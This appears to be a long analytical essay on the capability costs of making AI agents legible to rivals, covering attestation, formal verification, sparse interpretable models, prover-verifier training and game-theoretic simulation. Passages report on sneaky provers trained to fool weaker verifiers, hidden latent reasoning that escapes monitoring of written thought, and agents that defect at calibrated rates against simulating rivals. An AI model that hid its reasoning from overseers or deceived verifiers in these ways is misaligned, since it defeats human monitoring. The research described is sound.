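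In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a 3% slowdown would rarely decide whether a legible agent can compete. The legible agent averages 2p + 2q per encounter and the opaque one 3q, where p is the share of conditional cooperators and q the share of agents that cooperate with everybody. At full speed, the legible agent earns more when p is above 0.5q. If running 3% slower means 3% fewer encounters, the condition becomes 0.97(2p + 2q) > 3q, so p has to be above 0.55q. With a 39% slowdown, p has to be above 1.46q.

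These figures are for recent chips in steady use. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the older H100 leaves GPU memory and the links between GPUs unprotected, and that the B100 generation adds encryption for both. An agent that often switches between models would also slow down more than these figures suggest. Asad and Grunseid found that copying data to and from the GPU was 15 to 19 times slower with protection on, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which unprotected machines swapped models faster.

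The overhead is low, but a rival has to trust the chipmakers. Anyone who controlled the signing keys of Intel and Nvidia could produce a valid report for software that never ran, and a flaw in the chips could let the machine's owner do the same. Asad and Grunseid assumed the enclave was secure and measured only its overhead. An enclave usually protects a customer from the company that runs the machine. Between rival agents, the machine's owner may have a reason to cheat, and has all the time and physical access needed to attack the chip. Running both agents in a data centre that neither side controls would reduce this risk, but both sides would then have to trust its operator.

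### Proofs about all future runs

Formal verification supports the behaviour claim. Someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do, and then proves that the program meets it on every input the specification covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof writing is a good job for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof. A rival that runs the checker itself does not have to trust the agent's owner or the AI that wrote the proof.

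Until recently, this method was rarely used on software because writing the proofs took so much labour. The standard example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system). Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

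Verification is clearly far cheaper than it was, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification says it should. The Anthropic proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, so a library could pass and still return wrong answers. These proofs also cover only inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) complains that people use "formally verified" for many different guarantees, and that systems so labelled can still have bugs.

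AI systems can also prove richer properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports a proof that the code behind the messaging app Signal has several of the security properties its designers intended, including that it authenticates the parties to a conversation. A team of AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the existing, unmodified code. The proof checker can check those lines, but a reader has to trust about 26,000 lines that state what was proved and how the processor works.

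Checking a long proof also takes computing time. Keles puts the output of the Anthropic project at a billion lines, about 5,000 times the length of the seL4 proof. A rival with a small computing budget may be unable to check even a ready-made proof before it has to act.

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved their results about machine code, the form in which a program runs. An enclave's fingerprint identifies this machine code, not the source code that most programmers write and read. A proof about the source code does not rule out errors introduced by the compiler, the program that translates it into machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about an entire compiled program running on Linux, for the x86 processors that most servers use. A rival can use remote attestation to check which machine code is running and a proof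 of this kind to establish what that code will do.

This combination works for an agent whose decision rule is an ordinary program. DupocBot's specification is little more than the rule in its name, but specifications are often harder to write. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to deciding what to prove and how to model the system.

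That difficulty is still unsolved for large neural networks. Nobody knows how to state "this model keeps its bargains" as a property of a trillion weights, so a proof-writing AI has nothing to prove. Verification can still help with the software that runs the network. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* mentions SF-Tensor, a company that is formalising PTX, Nvidia's low-level language for GPUs, to prove that GPU programs are correct. Such a proof could show that the chip multiplies and adds the network's weights correctly, but not whether the network will cooperate or defect.

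## The capability cost of being built to be understood

Formal verification can't yet show whether a large network will keep its agreements, but a designer can train the network so that its workings are easier to follow or its output is easier to check. Such training usually makes the network less accurate, more expensive to run, or both. More computing can often restore the lost accuracy, so a study's results depend on whether it compares models of equal accuracy or equal cost.

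The estimate used for slower hardware also shows roughly how large a loss an agent can bear in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As before, p is the share of conditional cooperators and q the share of agents that cooperate with everybody. If a legible agent gets through only a fraction f of the encounters that an opaque one manages with the same resources, it earns more when

p > (3/(2f) − 1)q.

If the agent loses a quarter of its encounters, p has to exceed q, and if it loses 99 in 100, p has to exceed 149q. So a legible agent can survive a moderate loss, but it can't survive losing 99 in 100 unless indiscriminate cooperators are very rare. The estimate leaves out income from work that involves no bargaining, where a less capable agent earns less.

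### Where simple models do just as well

Some researchers deny that interpretable models have to be less capable. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, a 2019 article by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and can draw on more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin and colleagues had an algorithm search for a short list of rules that predicted arrests in one Florida county. The list it found was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and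 for anyone with more than three.

The general argument starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If L* is the lowest error that any model of some type achieves, the Rashomon set contains every model f of that type with error L(f) ≤ L* + ε, where ε is a difference too small to matter. When this set is large, it has a good chance of containing a model simple enough to read. Semenova, Rudin and Parr developed the argument mathematically, and later work by the same group linked large Rashomon sets to noisy data. If an outcome depends heavily on chance, as a future arrest does, a complicated model can predict it little better than a simple one.

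Rudin's claim is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, debts or test results. A single pixel or letter means very little, so a model that works with images or text has to construct useful features, and much of the advantage of deep networks comes from doing this well. The networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote by hand fit this pattern, since they did well at Breakout and poorly on handwritten digits. Rudin was more hopeful about images, and pointed to classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks.

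Rudin acknowledged that finding a readable model, even where one exists, may take a lot of computing and expert labour. But the argument is encouraging for the part of an agent that decides whether to cooperate. Its decision rule might need only a few meaningful inputs, such as the rival's record and the size of the stakes, and a readable version might work just as well. An agent that negotiates in English or writes software also needs a language model, and it is easier to find capability losses from making that model readable.

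### Forcing most weights to zero

Language models are hard to read partly because a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by leaving each neuron with only a few connections. They trained small transformers, the standard type of network for language, on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, reaching about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough.

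To measure how readable the result was, the team at OpenAI wrote 20 small tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the average loss no higher than 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They removed each part by freezing it at its average value. What remains is called a circuit, and they measured interpretability by the number of connections in it, averaged over the tasks.

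The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron near the input responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information from one position in the text to another) uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The model then closes the quotation with the matching mark.

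A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Freezing the few parts in a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on the task, so the model relied on those parts to do it.

Someone inspecting an agent mainly wants to predict what it will do in new situations, and one of these circuits made that possible. This circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two, and the full model did make this mistake.

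These gains come with a loss of capability. In a network of fixed total size, cutting the number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the network wider with the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because training has more places to put those weights and each neuron has fewer of them. Scale therefore improves the whole trade-off curve. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

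Gao and colleagues estimate that training and using a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar capability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma estimate, even the lower figure gives the condition p > 149q. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the training expense "a terrible cost".

Much of this inefficiency comes from how GPUs work. A GPU is fast because it loads solid blocks of numbers and multiplies them in special circuits. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When the nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix, the GPU either uses the fast circuits and mostly multiplies by zero, or picks out the nonzero weights and multiplies them on the slower ones. Training adds to the inefficiency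 because the procedure must compute an update for every weight, including those at zero, before selecting which to keep.

Better engineering could recover part of the loss. Many neurons in the sparse models never activate, for example, and the researchers chose not to rebuild their code for speed. But they argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately, so it could never match the density of an ordinary chip. They don't expect models of this kind to reach the frontier.

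Size is also a limit. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Mistral Large 4 has tens of thousands of times as many. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both the size limit and the extra computing as unsolved problems.

### Whether a small circuit is a true account

A small, readable circuit can still misdescribe the network. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on three tasks in ordinary English and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. It then tried a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Nothing in the model's training could have taught it this rule, but the removal procedure still found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the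 time. That circuit had about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for a sensible task with pronouns. By deleting selected parts of a network, the procedure can therefore produce behaviour that the original network never had.

Another test is closer to a rival's problem. The model had to pick "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. The two people always had different genders in the sentences used to find the circuit, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. On new sentences where both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the 77 circuits that Drori extracted got these sentences almost entirely wrong. A rival relying on one of those circuits would have mispredicted the agent even if they understood the circuit perfectly.

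Drori blames the removal procedure, not the sparse training. The experiments also set deleted parts to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Even so, the 16-fold figure probably overstates how much a reader gains, since it counts connections and doesn't measure whether the circuit behaves like the model on new inputs.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights rather than circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They accepted a rule only if it also held on text the language model had not seen. By their strictest test, 15% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model of Gao and colleagues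 had such a rule, as did 9.6% in a second sparse model and 1.5% in a dense model with the same design as the second. Sparse training clearly helped, but it left at least 85% of the nonzero weights without a reliable short description.

### Cheaper ways to make a network readable

Limiting how many neurons are active at once seems to reduce a model's capability much less than limiting the number of weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained five-layer models on short children's stories. Each layer of the main model has 8,192 neurons in the part that processes each word separately, but only the eight most active may pass on a signal for any word. In a test of readability, GPT-4o-mini described a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 other texts would activate it. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time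 for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

The price was width, since the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one. The researchers trained 35 models and found that their loss roughly followed

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M is the width relative to the narrowest model and K is the number of active neurons. To go from 64 active neurons to eight without any loss of quality, a designer has to make the layer about 2.3 times as wide. This is a far milder exchange than the hundredfold cost of sparse weights, and large models already use designs that add width without adding much computation. But the formula comes from tiny models that write children's stories, and a description that identifies when a neuron fires does not explain what the network then does with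 it.

Some of this readability may not reduce capability. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its ordinary neurons as with the features that researchers extract using a separate, specially trained network.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test so far, Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Just before the output layer, a module rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of three parts: more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable names, about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns itself, and a remainder. The output layer only adds things up, so each candidate word's score splits exactly into contributions from each concept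 and from the remainder.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without this module over a thousandfold range of computing budgets and found that it shifts performance by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases. The module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B, so experiments on very small models can make interpretability seem to hurt performance far more than it does. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of models of similar size whose training used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The difference in training makes it hard to say how much of that gap the module caused, and it may be only a small part. Even if legibility caused the whole gap and made the agent lose a tenth of its encounters, p would only have to exceed 0.67q.

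The model loses little capability, but it is only partly legible. When the team removed the remainder, the part of each prediction that bypasses the concepts, capability fell so much that they put it back. In the finished model, about 12% of the total score still comes from the remainder, and some of the other 88% comes from unnamed concepts. The layers that determine which concepts activate are also as opaque as those of an ordinary network. A rival could see which concepts produced a particular reply, but would still have to guess which ones the model will use in the next encounter.

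### The legibility tax

An agent's internals don't have to be readable if it can produce work that others can check. A reader might verify a solution to a mathematics problem section by section without knowing anything about the network that wrote it. An agent that supplies evidence of its own cooperation is in a similar position, because it has to persuade a reader that may be weaker than itself.

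Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write checkable solutions in 2024, using a contest between two models. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a weaker model, estimates the probability that each one is correct. The training goes as follows:

1. The prover plays one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
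2. The verifier trains on solutions from both roles and learns to tell the correct ones from the wrong ones.
3. The prover trains again against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats.

If this process reaches its ideal end point, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution that anyone could write. Between rivals, the ability to reject wrong solutions is the valuable one. The sneaky prover helps the verifier learn it by looking for the verifier's mistakes during training, as a hostile rival would later.

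Training a model to be checkable lowered its accuracy, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues named the legibility tax. On grade-school mathematics, their checkable model solved 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a larger gap in a similar contest between smaller models. The base model solved 9.6% of the test problems. Training for correctness alone raised this to 57.0%, but training for both correctness and checkability raised it only to 22.3%.

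If an agent's encounters fell in proportion to its accuracy, p would have to exceed q under the tax in the original experiment and 2.8q under the tax in the rerun. Neither threshold is likely to be a fixed consequence of making an agent checkable. Kim and Lee suspect that accuracy dropped in the rerun partly because the provers could not reason before writing their solutions. Asking one model to pursue two goals also seems to matter, since they removed almost all of the tax by having a separate translator model do the rewriting. They did not test whether people found any of the solutions easier to check, so their rerun measures the accuracy lost much better than the legibility gained.

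### Reasoning in words

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader with access to this text can look for signs of a plan to defect. The text may not reflect everything that produced the answer, but it is much easier to read than weights. Training a model to keep its reasoning readable can reduce its accuracy somewhat. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning. Rewarding the model for sticking to one language made the text more readable but the answers slightly less accurate.

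Training that improves performance can also work against readability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined how well the written reasoning of models trained on problems with checkable answers reveals what determined their results. Allowing longer reasoning during training sometimes raised performance but made monitorability improve less. Reasoning was also less revealing on harder test problems, which is a drawback for anyone relying on it to judge an agent, since the most important bargains may well be the hard ones.

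Writing also takes time, because a model produces its reasoning one token after another and each token needs another pass through the network. Some researchers have trained models to reason in their hidden states, the numbers inside the network, instead of in words. Until recently, this worked poorly in all but the smallest models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) presents a method called LOTUS that largely closes the gap. The table gives the percentage of grade-school mathematics problems solved by models of three sizes, and the time the largest model spent thinking about each problem. The earlier hidden-state method in the table is the strongest one in the paper's main comparison.

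| Reasoning | 124 million parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion | Thinking time at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 | none |
| Written | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 | 339 ms |
| Hidden, earlier method | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 163 ms |
| Hidden, LOTUS | 44.1 | 57.3 | 70.0 | 133 ms |

With the earlier method, a model of 3 billion parameters was nine percentage points less accurate when its reasoning was hidden than when it wrote its steps down. With LOTUS the gap is 1.5 points, and hidden reasoning is 2.5 times as fast. The written steps in this test were terse formulas. When Fan and colleagues used full English sentences, which are easier to read, the two approaches were equally accurate within the margin of error, but written reasoning took 6.9 times as long. So at this scale, readable reasoning now takes longer but is about as accurate as hidden reasoning.

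Including the time to read the question and write the answer, the model with terse written steps took 384 milliseconds per problem and LOTUS took 181. If an agent's income depended entirely on speed, a delay of this size would require p to exceed 2.2q. LOTUS saves time by working in parallel, not by calculating less. It runs 150 positions through the network together and repeats this six times, whereas a written chain has to wait for each token. In practice the disadvantage of written steps is probably smaller, because Fan and colleagues timed one problem at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle during written reasoning. A busy server can fill that idle capacity with other requests.

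Hidden reasoning can sometimes be read. LOTUS trains each hidden position to match a token in the steps of a written solution. When the hidden states are passed through the model's ordinary output layer, the most likely token is the correct one 70.9% of the time. This training also improved accuracy, with the same design solving 70.0% of problems with it and 63.3% without it.

These results come from small models and short problems, nearly all of which take six steps or fewer. For harder work, the best design may combine both kinds of reasoning. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) tested a programming model that passes its hidden states through the network a second time before producing each token. On difficult benchmarks, this loop alone improved scores by less than ten points. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, scores rose by more than the sum of the separate gains from looping and writing.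 A designer who removed the loop to keep more of the reasoning in words would therefore lose more than the loop contributes on its own.

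## Simple or predictable play against a more complex rival

An agent with a short, readable decision rule may have two separate disadvantages against an opaque rival. The rule may be simple, so the rival can remember and react to more than the agent can, and it may be visible, so the rival can work out the agent's next move. The two often occur together because designers simplify agents to make them readable, but they do very different amounts of harm. In a zero-sum game, being simple does the agent little harm, while being predictable can make it lose every round.

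### How much simplicity costs

Game theorists often model a simple player of a repeated game as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the current state and the opponent's latest move determine the next state. A player that always defects needs one state. Tit for tat needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A player that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the 100th needs 100, because it has to count the rounds.

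The number of states measures how much of the past a player can keep track of. Neyman explains in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the smallest automaton for a strategy has one state for each different way the strategy can continue. A program that counts to a million has a million states but takes only a few lines of code, so an agent can have many states and still be legible.

The standard test case is matching pennies. An agent and its rival each show heads or tails. The rival wins a point from the agent if the two match and loses one to the agent if they differ. Either player can guarantee an average score of 0 by choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

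In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991 working paper, journal article 1993), Ben-Porath asked how much larger the rival must be to do better than this. The agent can use any automaton with n states and the rival any with m. Each may pick its automaton at random before play, but the automaton itself makes no random choices. Ben-Porath proved that the rival's long-run advantage disappears as n grows, provided that (ln m)/n tends to zero. This is true even if the rival has n¹⁰⁰ states. The result holds for every zero-sum game, meaning one in which the players' payoffs always add up to zero.

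The agent's defence is to draw a random sequence of n moves before the game and repeat it forever. The rival starts each repetition in one of its m states, which determines how it will respond to the agent's moves over the next n rounds, so it has at most m ways of playing a repetition. In matching pennies, the chance that any given one of these wins by an average of ε points or more per round is at most e^(−nε²/2). The chance that at least one does is at most m times that, which tends to zero as n grows unless m grows exponentially with n. With n = 10,000, a rival with a billion states has less than one chance in a trillion of averaging even 0.1 points per round.

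A rival with exponentially more states wins. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) proved that beating every n-state automaton in all but finitely many rounds of this game takes about 2ⁿ states, and that 2ⁿ times some polynomial in n is enough. For n = 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. But a machine with only n bits of working memory already has 2ⁿ states, so the gap is less reassuring than it looks. The agent also has to store its n random moves, but the state count ignores them because they are a fixed part of its program. In practice, the rival needs roughly enough memory to store the sequence. A modern computer can easily store a one-megabyte sequence, but the rival would first have to watch about eight million rounds.

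All this assumes that the rival does not know which automaton it faces. Ben-Porath showed that a rival that does know needs only n states, the same number as the agent, to win every round. It tracks the agent's current state and always plays the winning reply.

Hiding only the agent's starting state barely helps, since Makarov describes an automaton with n² states that wins wherever the agent starts. Hiding the moves helps far more, because a rival that doesn't know which move goes with which state needs nearly 2ⁿ states of its own, even if it knows that the agent steps through n states in a fixed cycle.

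### Complexity and cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, limits on complexity can help both players. If they know they will play exactly T rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. Without limits on complexity, both defect throughout. But a player has to count the rounds to cooperate until the end and then defect, which takes T states.

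In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that near-complete cooperation is possible even when the players have more than enough states to count the rounds. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players' limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, some equilibrium gives payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. The players begin by exchanging random messages, coded as moves, and each defects from then on if the other fails to confirm them. Handling the messages uses up the states that a player would need to count the rounds. Once both players have exponentially many states in T, they defect throughout, as they would with no limit. A known limit on an agent's memory can therefore make its cooperation more credible.

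A preference for simplicity has a different effect from a limit on complexity. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied players who care about simplicity as well as payoffs. In one version, a player chooses the smallest automaton among those that earn the most. If its partner always cooperates, the player never uses the state in which it would punish a defection, so it drops that state. The partner can then defect safely. Equilibria with cooperation therefore begin with a period of mutual defection, which keeps the punishing states in use. A designer who removes behaviour that an agent does not normally show might also remove the threat that deters rivals from defecting.

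This preference also rules out many deals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or take turns exploiting each other, but they cannot combine the two patterns. The lopsided deal that gave one player 0.5 and the other 2.5 is no longer possible. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) found that if each state slightly reduces a player's payoff and players may choose their automata at random, every feasible payoff above the players' floors becomes possible again.

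### Reading the odds and reading the coin

Being inspectable is a disadvantage even in a single round of matching pennies. Suppose the agent shows heads with probability h. A rival that knows h but not the result of the draw shows the more likely side and wins |2h − 1| points on average, which is 0.2 when h is 0.6 and 0 when h is 0.5. A rival that can read the result wins 1 point whatever h is.

An agent that discloses a deterministic program lets its rival predict its moves. Adding a pseudorandom number generator does not help if the rival can see the seed, the starting number from which the generator calculates its output. The rival can run the same calculation and get the same move.

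Private randomness solves the problem. The program takes a fresh bit from a source the rival can't see or predict, such as a device that measures physical noise, and shows heads if the bit is 1. The rival can still check every line of code, but it learns only that h is 0.5. Running a copy of the program doesn't help, because the copy draws its own bits. A single-state automaton can play this way and is safe against a rival of any size. This is why Neyman calls the theory of two-player zero-sum games "trivial" for automata that can randomise.

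The rival may want to check afterwards that the agent followed its published rule. To allow this, the agent can publish a fingerprint of a long random number before the round, use the number's first bit to choose its move, and reveal the number later. This does not prove that the owner chose the number at random, but in matching pennies an owner who chooses predictably hurts only itself.

How much an agent loses by doing without private randomness depends on how often such contests occur. If one encounter in ten were a round of matching pennies against a capable reader, a deterministic legible agent would lose an average of 0.1 points per encounter. These rounds would add 0.1 to c in the condition 2p > q + c, but they would add nothing if the agent had private randomness.

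### Paying to simulate an opponent

Most real encounters mix conflict with a chance of mutual gain, and reading a rival usually takes resources. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, including the result of any random choice.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers an AI to manage the money. If Alice trusts the AI and it cooperates, each side makes $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. Alice can also walk away, in which case neither side gains anything. Without simulation, she walks away in every equilibrium, because Bobble would defect if she trusted it.

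Now suppose that Alice can simulate the AI for c thousand dollars and then trust it only if it is going to cooperate. She can't do this every time in equilibrium. If Bobble always cooperated, she would save the fee and trust it blindly, and then Bobble would defect. Instead, each side randomises so that the other is indifferent between its options:

- Bobble defects with probability d. Simulating saves Alice an average of 100d and costs her c, so d = c/100.
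- Alice simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts blindly. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and 150(1 − s) by defecting, so s = 5/6.

At a price of $7,000, Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice makes $16,250 on average and Bobble makes $25,000, so both do better than if Alice had walked away.

Lowering the price of simulation makes Bobble more honest but does not make Alice check more often, since s does not depend on c. Her average profit is 25 − 1.25c, which reaches zero at a price of $20,000. Below that price, Bobble makes $25,000 whatever simulation costs. An agent's owner therefore has a strong reason to make simulation cheap enough for the deal to happen, but no reason in this game to make it any cheaper.

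Kovařík and colleagues proved that the same thing happens whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to a move. Leaving aside certain ties, if simulation takes few enough resources, it always creates an equilibrium that is better for both. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away still exists, so simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

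In zero-sum games, only the player who simulates the other can gain from it. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. Suppose two partners could start a business that would earn each of them 100. One would keep its share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The other could try to guess the password and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. If simulation takes little effort, the second partner can use it to learn the password. The first partner expects this and refuses to start the business, so both end up worse off than if simulation took too much effort to use.

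Being read can also be an advantage at the reader's expense. The table shows another of their games, with the reader's payoff first.

| | Agent plays left | Agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Reader plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Reader plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The agent does better with left whatever the reader plays, so without simulation the reader expects left and plays down, which gives the reader 2 and the agent 1. If the reader simulates, the agent can choose right, knowing that the reader will see this and play up, which gives the agent 2 and the reader 1. When simulation is free, this outcome becomes a second equilibrium. If someone pays the reader to simulate, the original equilibrium disappears.

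Kovařík and colleagues constructed a game in which a deal is unfair to the reader if it never simulates the agent and unfair to the agent if the reader always does. Since either can refuse to play, both gain only when simulation reduces the reader's payoff, but not by too much.

### When the reader sees only the odds

Private randomness protects an agent in matching pennies, but it can destroy trust. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies players who can learn the probabilities of an agent's moves but not which move it will draw. In the paper's version of the trust game, Alice and Bob each make $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains the same amount. Simulating the robot costs $2,000.

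Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after simulating it. By the same reasoning, he keeps lowering the rate until the robot cooperates five times in six, when trusting it earns Alice nothing on average. She then can't recover the simulation fee, so she doesn't simulate, and therefore walks away. Kovařík and colleagues proved that this kind of simulation creates no equilibrium better for both players in any game where the simulated agent sees the simulator's move before choosing its own.

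Reading the robot's odds of cooperating works better if Alice can also trust it partially, for smaller stakes. Suppose partial trust earns each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and moves $25,000 from Alice to Bob if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice switches from full to partial trust, which costs Bob money. In equilibrium, Bob has a 92% chance of sending a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time and an 8% chance of sending one that always defects. Alice averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

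In the password game, a partner that picks the password with private randomness can let others read its program without revealing the password. Kovařík and colleagues built on this to show that in some games both players gain if one sees only the probabilities of the other's actions, but not if it also sees which action was drawn.

The failure in the basic trust game depends on the reader always making its best reply to what it has read. Alice trusts the 99% robot because at that point she does better by trusting it. A reader that is itself a committed program, such as DupocBot, could refuse any robot that might defect, and Bob would then gain nothing by lowering the odds that his robot cooperates. An agent that wants such a reader's trust should keep randomness out of its decision to cooperate and use it only for moves that a rival could exploit if it predicted them.

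### Where predictability costs nothing

In a pure equilibrium, where neither player randomises, each side already expects the other's move and has chosen its best reply. The rival therefore learns nothing new by reading the move. Kovařík and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium remains an equilibrium when simulation is possible, whether simulation is free or lowers the simulator's payoff.

In a zero-sum game, an agent's loss from being predictable is the average payoff it can guarantee by randomising, minus the most it can guarantee with a move its rival knows in advance. In matching pennies this loss is 0 − (−1) = 1. In chess it is zero, because both players see the whole board and perfect play requires no randomness. A perfect chess program would therefore lose nothing if its code were public. But real programs make mistakes, and a rival with the code could search for a line of play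 that beats the program and use it every time.

Being predictable helps when players mainly need to coordinate. If two people want to meet at one of several cafés, both gain when one can see where the other is going. If they prefer different cafés, the one whose choice is visible has the advantage, because the other's best reply is to follow.

An agent can also be predictable without always making the same move. DupocBot uses no randomness, but its move depends on the rival's program, so even a rival that predicts it perfectly cannot exploit it.

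## What a rival gains by reading: bargaining limits and copied methods

In most real deals, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that agree to cooperate must still decide how to divide the gains. Each agent has a limit, the worst terms it would accept, and a rival that can read this limit can push the agent right up to it. But if the rival reads that the agent will firmly refuse to pay more than a certain price, the rival may have to settle for that price. Legibility can therefore help or hurt a bargaining agent, depending on which part of it the rival can read.

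### What the seller can read

Suppose a seller names a price for an item that costs it nothing to supply, and a buyer's agent accepts or refuses. The item's value to the buyer, v, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the buyer's agent is opaque, the seller knows only this distribution. At a price of x, the buyer accepts when v is at least x, which has probability 1 − x, so the seller earns x(1 − x) on average. The seller earns the most at x = 1/2. At that price, half of all buyers refuse, and the buyer gains 1/8 on average and the seller 1/4.

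If the seller can read v, it charges v. Every sale goes through, so the total gain rises from 3/8 to 1/2, but the seller takes all of it. The buyer loses its 1/8, which it had only because the seller didn't know v. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) starts from the more general observation that a party to a contract that learns the other's private information sets terms that leave the other no better off than walking away.

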